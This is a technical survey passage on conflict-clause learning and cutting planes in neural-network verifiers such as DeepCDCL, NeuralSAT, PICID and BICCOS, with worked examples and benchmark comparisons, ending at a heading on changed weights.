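The new clause involves only levels 3 and 6. The solver returns to level 3, the second most recent level in the clause, and erases everything after it. Neuron 5 is still inactive there, so the clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. Ordinary backtracking would have kept the decisions from levels 4 and 5. When it later reversed them, it might have made neuron 1 active again and run into the same conflict.

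Such a jump erases the decisions at levels 4 and 5, which may have been good, and the solver may have to make them again. It also leaves the search without a complete tree to show which regions it has finished, so the learned clauses have to serve as that record.

How far back the solver jumps depends more on which decisions are in the core than on how many there are. If a path closes at level 40 and the clause comes from the decisions at levels 2 and 40, the solver returns to level 2. Including one unnecessary decision from level 39 would stop it at level 39. A core from levels 1, 2 and 40 therefore allows a much longer jump than a smaller core from levels 39 and 40. This is a good reason to run the deletion filter from the deepest decisions upward, after setting aside the last one.

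### Planet and DeepCDCL

Planet, published by Ehlers in 2017, was an early attempt to apply this machinery to neural networks. It paired a SAT solver with a linear program and obtained its cores with the elastic filter, which required solving several more linear programs for each core. Liu and colleagues name two other weaknesses: the SAT solver chose the next neuron without information about the network, and Planet made too little use of the tighter bounds that follow a split. Duong and colleagues report that neither Planet nor Reluplex scales to realistic networks, so Planet is now mainly of historical interest.

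DeepCDCL, a verifier by Liu and colleagues from March 2024, uses Z3 for the clauses, Marabou for the subproblems and Gurobi for the linear programs. It gets its clauses from the whole path of a closed leaf, from bound propagation, and from the elastic filter, whose cores need not be minimal. In bound propagation, when a split fixes the phase of another neuron, DeepCDCL records that implication as a clause.

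The elastic filter was slow, so Liu and colleagues moved it out of DeepCDCL's main search. A solver thread puts each refuted path into a shared pool and continues searching. Separate analyzer threads take the newest path, look for a core and put the resulting clause into a second pool, from which every solver collects new clauses at the start of its next step. Sometimes the linear program cannot refute a path even with all the decisions included, and the ordinary filter would need many rounds to detect this. DeepCDCL therefore tests the full set of decisions first and then narrows it down by binary search.

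Liu and colleagues compared DeepCDCL with Marabou, giving each 20 threads. DeepCDCL used ten for solving and ten for analysis. On ACAS Xu, with 45 networks, four properties and a limit of 30 minutes per query, DeepCDCL gave 47 more UNSAT answers and two more SAT answers than Marabou. It was more than ten times as fast on 24 queries, and 205 times as fast on one of them.

The gains on MNIST were smaller. The test covered seven networks and the 470 queries left after Liu and colleagues removed 97 for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. DeepCDCL was at least 25% faster than Marabou on 75 queries, including one on which it was 1,478 times as fast. It gave four more UNSAT answers but found six fewer counterexamples. Liu and colleagues explain that Marabou's threads spread over more of the search space, while a DeepCDCL solver that enters a subtree without a counterexample stays there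 until it has refuted all of it.

A case study shows what short cores can do. The network has two layers of 256 neurons, and the query asks whether small changes can turn an image of a 1 into a 6. Marabou explored 179 states and closed 90 paths, whereas DeepCDCL explored 17 states and closed five. Call three of the neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$:

1. The first core is {$a$ active}, so $a$ must be inactive everywhere.
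2. The next core is {$a$ inactive, $b$ active}, so $b$ must be inactive too.
3. DeepCDCL returns to the top of the tree and fixes $b$ there. With the new bounds, Marabou finds that $c$ cannot be active.
4. The last core is {$a$ inactive, $c$ inactive}. Both of these phases are already certain, so the query is UNSAT.

None of these cores has more than two decisions. With whole-path clauses, DeepCDCL could not have drawn any of these conclusions near the top of the tree. But this is one tree, picked as an illustration, and its robustness radius of 0.05 is not one of the three in the MNIST benchmark.

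The benchmark results don't isolate the effect of clauses, let alone minimal ones. DeepCDCL also splits the input region a limited number of times before it splits neurons, which Liu and colleagues say considerably speeds up verification of networks with few inputs. It also reduces the data that Marabou copies when backtracking. Both changes could account for part of the ACAS Xu results.

### NeuralSAT

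NeuralSAT follows DPLL(T), the standard design of SMT solvers. Its arithmetic check combines a linear program with bound propagation. When the bounds determine another neuron's phase, NeuralSAT adds that phase to the path without a decision. The extra step increased running time by an average of about 4%.

Duong and colleagues trace a complete run on a small network. The inputs are $x_1$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-2, 2]$, the bad output is $y > 0$, and

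$$
h_1 = \max(0, -0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = -h_1 + h_2 - 1 .
$$

1. Without decisions, the bounds allow $y$ up to 1. NeuralSAT makes neuron 2 inactive.
2. The bounds now give $y \le -1$, so the path closes. NeuralSAT learns the clause $r_2$ and returns to the root.
3. Unit propagation makes neuron 2 active. The input to neuron 1 is then at least 0.5, so neuron 1 is active as well. The bounds still allow $y$ up to 0.5.
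4. With both phases fixed, the linear program has no solution. Neuron 1's phase followed from neuron 2's, so conflict analysis removes it and learns $\neg r_2$. This contradicts the clause $r_2$, and the query is UNSAT.

Step 4 shortens the clause without a solver call because one of the two phases in the rejected set follows from the other. This kind of analysis removes such implied phases, but not a decision that was irrelevant from the start. Duong and colleagues describe no step that would remove an irrelevant decision, such as the deletion filter or tracing a certificate. The average clause length is 16, but the paper gives no path lengths to compare it with, so we can't tell how much the clauses shrink.

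Restarts are central to NeuralSAT's design. After 300 branches or 50 seconds, it abandons the current tree, keeps the clauses and starts again, branching on neurons in a different order. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 hard image-classification queries that they generated, allowing at most three restarts per query. With restarts, NeuralSAT proved 58 of the queries, compared with 38 without them. The median number of decisions also fell by 9%, although the ten easiest queries took longer.

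This experiment leaves clause learning on in both versions. Restarts should make clauses more useful, for the reason given above, but a restart also gives the verifier a new order of neurons, which can help when a search has started badly. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would have limited benefit without clauses, but they don't test this. Clauses also aren't necessary for these queries, since α,β-CROWN proved all 60 and didn't learn clauses at the time.

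*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes VeriStable, a successor to NeuralSAT that searches in parallel by processing both children of a split at the same time. VeriStable does not need to backtrack, because the alternative to a failed decision is already among its open subproblems. Long jumps therefore don't help, and clauses help only by forcing phases in other subproblems or by closing those subproblems.

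The worked example in the VeriStable paper shows a learned clause that does not prune the current search. VeriStable makes one neuron inactive in one subproblem and active in another. The subproblem with the inactive neuron fails, so VeriStable learns that the neuron must be active, which the other subproblem already assumes. The clause rules out only the whole path, which here is a single decision. It can still help after a restart, and VeriStable keeps restarts for that purpose. VeriStable solves 12 times as many problems as the original NeuralSAT, but the paper credits this to restarts, the parallel search and a new procedure that detects neurons whose phase earlier decisions have settled.

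Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer's *NeuralSAT* describes the 2025 version of the verifier, which includes the parallel search and shares clauses among the subproblems. On the 2024 competition benchmarks, with 500 seconds per query, this version proved 1,296 properties, compared with 1,298 for α,β-CROWN and 1,201 for the 2024 version of NeuralSAT. Of the 95 additional proofs, 94 are on three benchmarks where Duong and colleagues credit the improvement to lower memory use on networks with many outputs and to sending small networks straight to a mixed-integer solver. The 2024 version already had clause learning.

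NeuralSAT splits inputs instead of neurons when a network has few inputs, as the ACAS Xu networks do. Its success on every ACAS Xu query is therefore no evidence about whether conflict clauses help.

### PICID

In their paper on proof minimization, Isac and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no verifier derived its clauses from proofs of UNSAT, and they suggested their own analysis as a starting point. They followed this suggestion in PICID, which first appeared in 2025 and which they revised in 2026. The SAT solver CaDiCaL makes the phase decisions, and Marabou checks them and reports any further phases that the bounds settle. Each time Marabou closes a path, PICID applies the dependency analysis and lemma removal described earlier to the leaf's certificate. It then builds a clause from the negation of each phase decision that set a bound the trace reaches, whether in the leaf's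 certificate or in that of a remaining lemma.

PICID stores the decisions found for each lemma, so it traces a lemma only once even if many leaves depend on it. It runs the same procedure when CaDiCaL requests the reason for a phase that Marabou derived from the bounds. Unlike the elastic filter, the procedure solves no further linear programs.

Isac and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has three inputs in $[0, 1]$ and two neurons. The neurons receive $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = 2x_2 + x_3$, the output is $y = h_2 - h_1$, and the bad output is $y \le -2$. With the auxiliary variables $a_i = h_i - z_i$, the equations are

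$$
\begin{aligned}
x_1 - x_2 - z_1 &= 0, & 2x_2 + x_3 - z_2 &= 0, & h_2 - h_1 - y &= 0,\\
h_1 - z_1 - a_1 &= 0, & h_2 - z_2 - a_2 &= 0. &&
\end{aligned}
$$

Marabou first derives a lemma. Since $z_2$ cannot be negative, neuron 2 is always active, so $a_2 \le 0$. It then splits on neuron 1. In the active branch, the certificate is $w = (1, -1, -1, -1, 1)$. Multiplying the equations by these numbers and adding them up gives

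$$
x_1 - 3x_2 - x_3 + a_1 - a_2 + y = 0 .
$$

The left side is at most $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 - 0 - 2 = -1$, which is the contradiction. Of the six bounds in this sum, only $a_1 \le 0$ comes from a decision, so PICID learns the clause that neuron 1 must be inactive. The sum uses the lower bound of $a_2$, not the upper bound from the lemma, so PICID leaves the lemma out of the proof. In the inactive branch, the output equation alone gives $-h_2 + h_1 + y \le -2$, where $h_1 \le 0$ comes from the decision. PICID therefore learns that neuron 1 must be active, which contradicts the first clause.

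Neither decision was necessary, so the minimal core is empty. The input to neuron 1 is at most 1, so $h_1 \le 1$ holds before any split, and with this bound the output equation still gives $-h_2 + h_1 + y \le -1$. PICID doesn't find this core because it tries to remove only lemmas and adds every decision that the trace reaches to the clause. The inactive branch had a margin of 2, and dropping its decision would have reduced that margin by only 1.

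The same thing can happen on the three-neuron path, where the certificate that adds up the three outputs uses every decision and no lemmas. PICID would turn that certificate into a clause for the whole path.

The proof with the fewest lemmas does not always give the shortest clause, although Isac and colleagues expect fewer lemmas to give a shorter one. Removing a lemma removes only the decisions that no remaining lemma depends on. Suppose a certificate has a margin of 0.65 and uses three lemmas. Lemma A contributes 0.4 and depends on five decisions. Lemmas B and C contribute 0.3 each, and both depend on the same sixth decision. Removing the lemmas with the smallest contributions first eliminates B and C, which leaves one lemma and a clause of five decisions. Removing A instead leaves two lemmas and a clause of one decision.

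### What PICID gains

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format, so the overhead of writing proofs affects both. The tests ran on ordinary processors, with a limit of 90 minutes per query for ACAS Xu and MNIST and 30 minutes for the other two benchmarks. The times below are averages over the queries that every method solved.

| Benchmark (queries) | UNSAT answers, Marabou and PICID | Time per UNSAT query | SAT answers, Marabou and PICID | Time per SAT query |
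|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 82, 95 | 522 s, 226 s | 40, 42 | 467 s, 241 s |
| CERSYVE (20) | 7, 8 | 174 s, 64 s | 10, 10 | 30 s, 11 s |
| SafeNLP (1,080) | 202, 246 | 94 s, 19 s | 578, 620 | 2.9 s, 1.4 s |
| MNIST (540) | 165, 209 | 343 s, 75 s | 36, 25 | 559 s, 845 s |

PICID is 2.3 to 5 times as fast on UNSAT queries. Its gains on SafeNLP and MNIST are substantial, but its additional UNSAT answer on CERSYVE is weak evidence of improvement because two of its eight proofs there failed the check.

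PICID's speed-up over Marabou on SAT queries ranges from 2.9 on CERSYVE to 0.66 on MNIST, where PICID is slower and finds 11 fewer counterexamples. DeepCDCL also found fewer counterexamples than Marabou on its MNIST networks. Clauses help a verifier finish regions that contain no counterexample. When a counterexample exists, the order in which the search visits regions can matter more, and both tools changed that order.

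With 16 processor cores, PICID can split a query into parts and solve them in parallel. It is then 4 to 10.2 times as fast as single-threaded Marabou on UNSAT queries, and it finds 54 counterexamples on MNIST. The parallel workers do not share clauses, so this extra speed comes from the hardware and from how PICID splits the query.

NeuralSAT solves more queries than PICID. Isac and colleagues could produce NeuralSAT proofs for only one of the four benchmarks, ACAS Xu. NeuralSAT solved all 180 queries there and returned 135 UNSAT answers, compared with PICID's 95. On the UNSAT queries that all methods solved, NeuralSAT took 49 seconds on average and PICID took 226. Isac and colleagues attribute the difference to fast bounding methods that PICID doesn't use because their results are hard to prove in detail. However, 94 of PICID's proofs passed the check in full, compared with 58 of NeuralSAT's,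 and NeuralSAT produced no proof for 55 of its UNSAT answers. Both tools learn clauses, but NeuralSAT normally splits inputs on networks like these, so the comparison doesn't reliably show which tool learns better clauses.

The comparison with Marabou comes closer to isolating the effect of clause learning, because PICID is built on Marabou. But the two solvers still differ in several ways. CaDiCaL adds its own clause learning and backjumping to PICID, and it chooses decisions partly with a heuristic that favors neurons from recent conflicts. Isac and colleagues did not run PICID with whole-path clauses, with lemma removal switched off, or with a deletion filter applied to the decisions.

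The experiments on DeepCDCL and NeuralSAT have the same gap, so none of the three designs isolates the effect of minimality. Isolating it would require running the same verifier, with a fixed rule for choosing neurons, once with whole-path clauses, once with cores read off certificates, and once with those cores reduced to minimal ones. The total runtime would have to include the time spent reducing the cores.

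### Clause learning in 2026

Besides the revised PICID, at least one new clause-learning system appeared in 2026. In March, Elsaleh and colleagues added a store of conflict clauses to Marabou and used CaDiCaL to check every subproblem against them. They turn the whole path to each closed leaf into a clause. This suits their purpose because they keep the clauses between runs, and a later run may split the neurons in a different order.

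Clause learning remains rare among competition tools. Of the 13 tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition, only NeuralSAT's mentions it, and neither Marabou nor PICID took part. Vibecheck, which came second, has no clause store and combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, has no clause store either, but it does learn from closed paths by turning them into cuts, which are linear constraints that tighten the bounds in other subproblems.

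## Using cores as cuts in bound-propagation verifiers

A conflict clause affects the search only after the path contains all but one of the core's decisions. Bound-propagation verifiers can use the same core earlier, as a linear inequality. The inequality can tighten the bounds in thousands of subproblems at once, including those that have not split on any of the core's neurons.

### From an infeasible path to an inequality

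The inequality needs a number for each neuron's phase. Let the indicator $\delta$ be 1 if an unstable neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. (Papers on the subject usually write it as $z$, which here already stands for the neuron's input.) If the neuron receives $z$ between $l$ and $u$ and outputs $h$, the constraints

$$
h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - \delta)
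$$

describe the ReLU exactly as long as $\delta$ is 0 or 1. Letting $\delta$ take any value in between gives the triangle relaxation again.

A cut is a linear inequality that every true solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. Adding it tightens the relaxation without excluding any counterexample.

Suppose a path has no solution, and let $A$ be the neurons it makes active and $I$ those it makes inactive. The sum $\sum_{A} \delta_i + \sum_{I} (1 - \delta_i)$ counts how many of the path's decisions a phase pattern agrees with. A counterexample must disagree with at least one, so its count is at most $|A| + |I| - 1$. Subtracting $|I|$ from both sides gives

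$$
\sum_{i \in A} \delta_i - \sum_{i \in I} \delta_i \le |A| - 1 .
$$

*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) derives this cut and builds a method called BICCOS around it. For integer values of $\delta$, the cut rules out the same patterns as the conflict clause. In the three-neuron network with $y \ge 1.5$ as the bad output, the path that makes neurons 1 and 3 inactive gives the cut $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$.

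For fractional values, the cut does something that the clause cannot. Take any two unsplit neurons whose inputs range over $[-1, 1]$, and suppose the verifier has learned $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$ for them. Adding the last constraint of each neuron gives

$$
h_1 + h_3 \le z_1 + z_3 + 2 - (\delta_1 + \delta_3) \le z_1 + z_3 + 1 .
$$

If $z_1 + z_3 = -1$, the cut forces both outputs to be 0, whereas the triangles alone allow their sum to reach 0.5. The clause has no effect here until the verifier splits one of the two neurons.

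### Why a shorter core gives a stronger cut

In the three-neuron network, making neuron 3 inactive is enough to contradict the query, so the minimal core gives $\delta_3 \ge 1$. The point $\delta_1 = \delta_3 = 0.5$ satisfies the longer cut, $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$, but violates the shorter one. At that point, the relaxation allows neuron 3 to receive 0 and output 1, because its input ranges over $[-2, 2]$. With $\delta_3 = 1$, its output must equal its input.

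The same holds for any core inside a larger one. Each extra "active" decision adds $\delta$ to the left side of the cut and 1 to the right, while each extra "inactive" decision subtracts $\delta$ from the left. Since $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1, any point that satisfies the shorter cut also satisfies the longer one. Zhou and colleagues prove this for integer values, and the same argument works for the fractional values that the relaxation allows.

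Cuts weaken quickly as cores get longer. A core of $k$ decisions excludes $1/2^k$ of the phase patterns, but its cut removes only $1/k!$ of the volume of the cube in which the $k$ indicators lie. The cut removes half the cube for two decisions, a sixth for three, and less than a three-millionth for ten. Volume is only a rough guide to how much a bound improves, but these figures suggest that removing unnecessary decisions matters more for cuts than for clauses.

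### Bound propagation with cuts

Ordinary bound propagation cannot handle inequalities that connect neurons in different layers, so verifiers previously needed a slow linear-programming solver to use them as cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which handles such cuts within bound propagation.

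Suppose the property holds if the network's output $f$ is never negative. For the cut $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$, GCP-CROWN chooses a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ and computes a lower bound on

$$
f + \beta\,(1 - \delta_1 - \delta_3) .
$$

The added term is never positive for a true solution, so a lower bound on this sum is also a lower bound on $f$. Any non-negative $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and the verifier adjusts $\beta$ step by step to raise the bound. With $\beta = 0$, the computation reduces to β-CROWN, the method without cuts. The whole computation runs on a GPU.

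Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from the mixed-integer solver CPLEX rather than from cores. They ran CPLEX on CPUs with branching turned off and used it only to generate general-purpose cuts for the root of the search tree. Meanwhile, the GPU ran branch and bound, adding new cuts as they arrived. It handled the easiest subproblems first so that the hard ones could use the stronger cuts that came later.

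GCP-CROWN solved all 300 queries in the oval20 benchmark, which has 100 for each of three small image classifiers, and averaged less than five seconds per query. On one of the networks, the cuts reduced the average number of branches from 208,018 to 2,581 and the average time from 118 seconds to four. On the harder oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of 30 properties, compared with 11 for the version of α,β-CROWN that won the 2021 competition.

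On larger classifiers, with 5.4 million to over 30 million parameters, however, Zhou and colleagues found that CPLEX could not solve even the first linear program within 200 seconds, so GCP-CROWN received no cuts. Branch and bound still closes subproblems on these networks, and BICCOS turns the closed subproblems into cuts without an outside solver.

### How BICCOS collects and shortens its cores

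BICCOS adds these steps to each round of branch and bound:

1. Split a batch of subproblems, compute their bounds, and collect the ones that turn out to be infeasible.
2. Score each decision on an infeasible path by how much it improved the bound when the verifier made it. The tree already stores these bounds.
3. Keep every decision whose multiplier in the current bound is positive. Among the rest, drop those with low scores.
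4. Compute the bound again with only the remaining decisions. If it still proves infeasibility, these decisions form a core, and BICCOS adds the corresponding cut.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the shorter core until the check fails.
6. Merge pairs of cuts where possible, and apply all the cuts to every open subproblem.

Merging cuts works like resolution on clauses. Adding the cuts $\delta_1 + \delta_2 \le 1$ and $\delta_1 - \delta_2 \le 0$ gives $2\delta_1 \le 1$, so $\delta_1 \le 1/2$. Since $\delta_1$ must be 0 or 1, neuron 1 must be inactive.

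Steps 3 and 4 are essential because a cut made from the whole path, like a whole-path clause, has no effect within the same tree.

Zhou and colleagues also had to extend GCP-CROWN, which could give incorrect bounds after branching fixed an indicator that appears in a cut. Their version handles fixed indicators inside the bound computation, so all subproblems can share one list of cuts.

Two changes to the search help BICCOS find short cores. It explores the tree breadth-first, because paths near the root have fewer decisions. Before the main search, it can also grow several shallow trees that split on different neurons. Even a whole-path cut from one tree can prune another, since the other tree may not have split on the same neurons. In the experiments, this stage ran for five rounds, each splitting the 50 most promising subproblems into 400 new ones. BICCOS then kept only the tree it had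 expanded most often, along with the cuts from all the trees.

### How close the shortened cores are to minimal

Step 4 accepts a reduced set only after proving it infeasible, so the result is a core. The background for this proof includes the cuts found so far, which is safe because every counterexample satisfies them.

This procedure doesn't guarantee a minimal core, though. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues ran steps 3 and 4 only once per path and set the share of decisions to drop at 50%. A path of 40 decisions therefore yields a core of at least 20, even if two would be enough, unless merging shortens the cut further. They also shortened cores only during the first 40 rounds of branch and bound.

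The score can also miss an unnecessary decision, because it measures how much a decision helped when the verifier made it, and a later decision can make the earlier one redundant. In the three-neuron network, suppose the verifier first makes neuron 1 inactive and then neuron 3. With the triangle relaxation, the largest possible $y$ falls from 4 to 2.5 and then to 1, so both decisions have a score of 1.5. BICCOS drops only decisions that score below a threshold, and neither does when the scores are tied, so it keeps both and learns the cut $\delta_1 + \delta_3 \ge 1$. The deletion filter would remove the first decision and obtain the stronger cut $\delta_3 \ge 1$.

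The multipliers also don't reliably show which decisions are necessary. A positive multiplier shows that the current bound uses a decision, but a different bound might not need it. A decision can be necessary even if its multiplier is zero, because the multiplier covers only the sign condition on the neuron's input, such as $z \le 0$, while the decision also replaces the neuron's triangle relaxation with an exact line. Dropping the decision brings the triangle back, which can weaken the bound enough to invalidate the proof.

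In exchange, BICCOS needs only one extra bound computation per path, while the deletion filter could need one per decision. Shortening still took 3 to 20 seconds in total on hard queries, and growing the extra trees took another 2 to 10 seconds. When the time limit is short, the cuts may not save as much time as they took to produce.

### What the cuts gain

Zhou and colleagues compared several versions of the verifier on the same hardware. The first row below averages results over seven MNIST and CIFAR classifiers, each tested on 200 images with 200 seconds allowed per query. The other rows give results on competition benchmarks. Each entry is the percentage of queries for which the verifier proved the property.

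| Benchmark | No cuts | CPLEX cuts | BICCOS, one tree | BICCOS, several trees first | BICCOS, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven MNIST and CIFAR networks | 51.4 | 53.8 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

The automatic version decides for each problem whether to grow extra trees and whether to add cuts from CPLEX. On the large CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet networks, where CPLEX produces no cuts, the one-tree version proves six and five more properties out of 200, respectively, than the version without cuts, a consistent but modest gain. On CIFAR-100, at most 168 properties can hold because attacks disprove the rest, and BICCOS proves 125. On oval22, whose networks are small enough for CPLEX, CPLEX's general-purpose cuts help more than the cuts from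 cores, and combining the two works best.

Growing several trees first does not improve average performance in these results. The paper's text says it significantly improves performance and cites 54.5% verified on one CIFAR network, but the results table lists that figure under the automatic version. The extra trees alone give 52.5% on that network, compared with 52.0% for one tree.

None of the versions uses cuts without shortening them, so there is no direct test of what shortening contributes. The one-tree column gives indirect evidence, because whole-path cuts have no effect in a single tree, so any gain from cuts there must come from the shortened ones. On the seven MNIST and CIFAR networks, that gain is 3.7 percentage points over no cuts. Nobody has run BICCOS with minimal cores, or even with repeated rounds of shortening, so it is unknown how much of the possible gain this captures.

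On queries that needed branching, the one-tree version found an average of only 91 to 169 cuts, depending on the benchmark. With cuts, the average number of subproblems fell from 63,810 to 18,614 on one CIFAR network and from 36,299 to 10,589 on the oval benchmark. It barely changed on Tiny ImageNet, from 907 to 903. On another CIFAR network, it rose from 1,566 to 26,609, possibly because the average with cuts includes hard queries that the version without cuts never solved.

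Zhou and colleagues also tested the BICCOS cuts without the graphics processor, by passing them to an ordinary mixed-integer solver. They compared this setup with Venus2, a verifier that gives such a solver its own constraints on which phases can occur together. The solver with BICCOS cuts was faster than Venus2 on all four benchmarks, even though Venus2 also splits the problem into several easier ones.

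Conflict clauses from SMT-style verifiers translate directly into cuts of the same form, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this conversion as future work. A verifier could therefore also use cores as cuts, whether they are read off certificates, as in PICID, or made minimal by the deletion filter.

### Cuts in the competition

BICCOS is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 points in the main track and gave 1,493 UNSAT answers. NeuralSAT, which learns clauses, scored 1,430.2 points and gave 1,382 UNSAT answers. Of the 13 tool descriptions from 2026 that Ladner and colleagues collected, only α,β-CROWN's mentioned cutting planes.

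These rankings are weak evidence of how much the cuts help, because the competition does not test the tool's parts separately. The tool also includes fast bound propagation, input splitting and a mixed-integer solver for small networks, and it had already won in 2021, before it had GCP-CROWN or BICCOS.

The 2025 version added domain clipping, another way to use linear constraints, which Zhou, Chavez and colleagues describe in *Clip-and-Verify*. Domain clipping removes parts of a subproblem that the constraints have already ruled out and tightens the bounds on neurons in the middle layers. The α,β-CROWN team reports that it can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

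## Reusing cores when the query or the network changes

The clauses and cuts discussed so far help with a single query, and most verifiers discard them once they have an answer. But people who verify networks usually run several related queries. To find how much noise an image can withstand, they run a series of queries at different radii. They may also compress a verified network to fit on a small device, and then need to verify the compressed version.

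Every old core remains a core if the new query only narrows the previous one. If the network's weights changed, any old core may no longer be a core, so the verifier has to test each one again.

### Cores under query refinement

A query refinement keeps the network and shrinks the input region, the set of bad outputs, or both. Any core $C$ of the old query is also a core of the refined one. If an input in the refined query's region produced the phases in $C$ and an output in its bad set, that input would also solve the old query together with $C$, because the old region and bad set contain the new ones. This is impossible because $C$ is a core of the old query.

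Elsaleh and colleagues state this result as a theorem about conflict clauses. The proof doesn't use the answer to the old query, so a clause stays valid even if that query was SAT or ran out of time. The clause is also valid whichever relaxation closed the path, because a core of the relaxed problem is also a core of the exact one.

A core can stop being minimal, however. In the three-neuron network with $y \ge 1.5$ as the bad output, {1 inactive, 2 inactive} is a minimal core when both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$. If the upper limit on both inputs is lowered to 0.5 and neuron 1 is inactive, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2$ and $h_3$ are at most 0.5 each, so $y \le 1$. The decision on neuron 1 is then a core by itself, and by symmetry so is the decision on neuron 2. The deletion filter can reduce the old core to a minimal one by testing only its two members, not the whole path.

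The theorem doesn't extend to larger input regions, where a core can become satisfiable. This is why {3 inactive} needed the input bounds earlier.

### A pool of clauses shared between queries

The clause store that Elsaleh and colleagues added to Marabou relies on this theorem. It stores each clause with the query that produced it, and every new query comes with a list of the earlier queries it refines.

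1. Start a fresh copy of the SAT solver CaDiCaL and load the clauses of the listed queries.
2. At each node of the search tree, propagate bounds as usual. If this closes the node, add its path to the pool as a clause, unless the pool already holds a shorter clause from the same query that covers it.
3. If the bounds don't settle the node, pass all the phases known so far to CaDiCaL, including those that follow from the bounds.
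4. If CaDiCaL finds that these phases contradict the clauses, discard the node. Otherwise, fix any further phases that the clauses force, and split.

Elsaleh and colleagues acknowledge that these whole-path clauses may contain unnecessary decisions and leave finding minimal clauses to future work. Whole-path clauses are useless within a single search tree because the tree already records which nodes are finished. That record is lost when the next query starts, and the clauses can then replace it.

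The three-neuron network can also be checked with $y \ge 2.3$ as the bad output. If neuron 1 is inactive, the triangle relaxation allows $y = 2.5$, so the verifier splits on neuron 3. Both children close, since $y$ is at most 1 if neuron 3 is inactive and at most 2 if it is active. The full paths to these children give the clauses $r_1 \lor r_3$ and $r_1 \lor \neg r_3$. The query itself is SAT, because the input $(1, 1)$ gives $y = 4$.

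If the query is then refined to $y \ge 2.4$, the relaxation still allows 2.5 when neuron 1 is inactive, so without the clauses the verifier would split on neuron 3 again. With them, CaDiCaL finds that neuron 3 would have to be both active and inactive, and the node closes without a split. The clauses can also close a much larger subtree at its root. If the old search closed every leaf below a node, the clauses from those leaves together rule out the node, and one call to the SAT solver can replace all the numerical work below it.

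Shorter cores would let unit propagation fix neurons earlier in the new search. On the first of the two paths, {3 inactive} is a core by itself, so the clause is $r_3$. The other path needs both decisions, so its clause is still $r_1 \lor \neg r_3$. From these two clauses, unit propagation makes neurons 3 and 1 active at the root. With the whole-path clauses, unit propagation can't fix either neuron until the verifier has decided one of them.

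### Three tasks made of related queries

Elsaleh and colleagues compared Marabou with and without the pool on three tasks. The last column of the table shows how many times inherited clauses pruned a subproblem or forced a phase.

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses recorded, average | Prunings and forced phases, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness radius, 1,000 MNIST images | 315.6 s, 160 solved | 233.5 s, 185 solved | 107.4 | 8.2 |
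| Input splitting, 491 queries | 84.1 s, 489 solved | 43.9 s, 491 solved | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Sufficient feature sets, 70 traffic signs | 848.5 features | 844.2 features | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The radius task is to find, to within 0.001, the largest change to an image that leaves its label intact. The search tests radii between a lower limit, at which the network is provably robust, and an upper limit, at which there is a known counterexample. An UNSAT answer raises the lower limit, and a SAT answer lowers the upper limit to the distance of the new counterexample.

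Clauses carry over only from larger radii to smaller ones, and the search never goes below a radius that it has proved safe. All the reused clauses therefore come from queries that were SAT or timed out. A SAT query stops when it finds a counterexample, so it leaves clauses only for the paths it had already closed. Even so, reuse made the search 1.35 times as fast and let it solve 25 more images, although more than 80% of the images remained unsolved with or without reuse.

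The queries for input splitting come from training a network that certifies a spacecraft's docking controller. The certificate is supposed to show that the spacecraft reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. Marabou first tries each query for five seconds. If it runs out of time, it cuts the widest input range in half and tries both halves with a limit 1.5 times as long. It repeats this whenever a half times out, for up to 20 minutes. Each half is a refinement of the query it came from, so it inherits that query's clauses, but the two halves don't share clauses with each other. Elsaleh and colleagues left out 189 of the 680 queries because Marabou solved them without a split.

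Reuse made this task 1.92 times as fast, the largest gain of the three, even though the pool held few clauses. One likely reason is that every parent query here has timed out, and the baseline discards that work. Saving a little time can also have a large effect if it lets an attempt finish within its limit, because Marabou then doesn't have to run two further attempts with longer limits.

The effect of the clauses is hard to isolate. In the radius task, reuse saved 82 seconds per image with only about eight prunings and forced phases. Some of these may have removed large subtrees. But Elsaleh and colleagues also changed Marabou so it can keep the encoded network in memory between queries, and they don't say whether the baseline had this feature.

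The third task looks for a minimal sufficient feature set, here a set of pixels that guarantees the label. The search frees a group of pixels and checks whether the label can change. If it can, the search tries a smaller group, which fixes more pixels and so refines the query. If it can't, the group stays free and the search moves on to other pixels. The next query then doesn't refine the previous one, so clauses from the previous query can't be reused.

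Only 70 of 1,000 traffic-sign images produced any clauses that a later query could use. On those 70, reuse made the feature sets 0.5% smaller within the time budget. Reuse gave no advantage for about the first 20 seconds and was sometimes slightly behind, but after that it tended to reach small sets sooner. The search treats a timeout as if the label could change, so the resulting sets are sufficient but may contain pixels that a longer run would have removed.

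### Cores under changed weights

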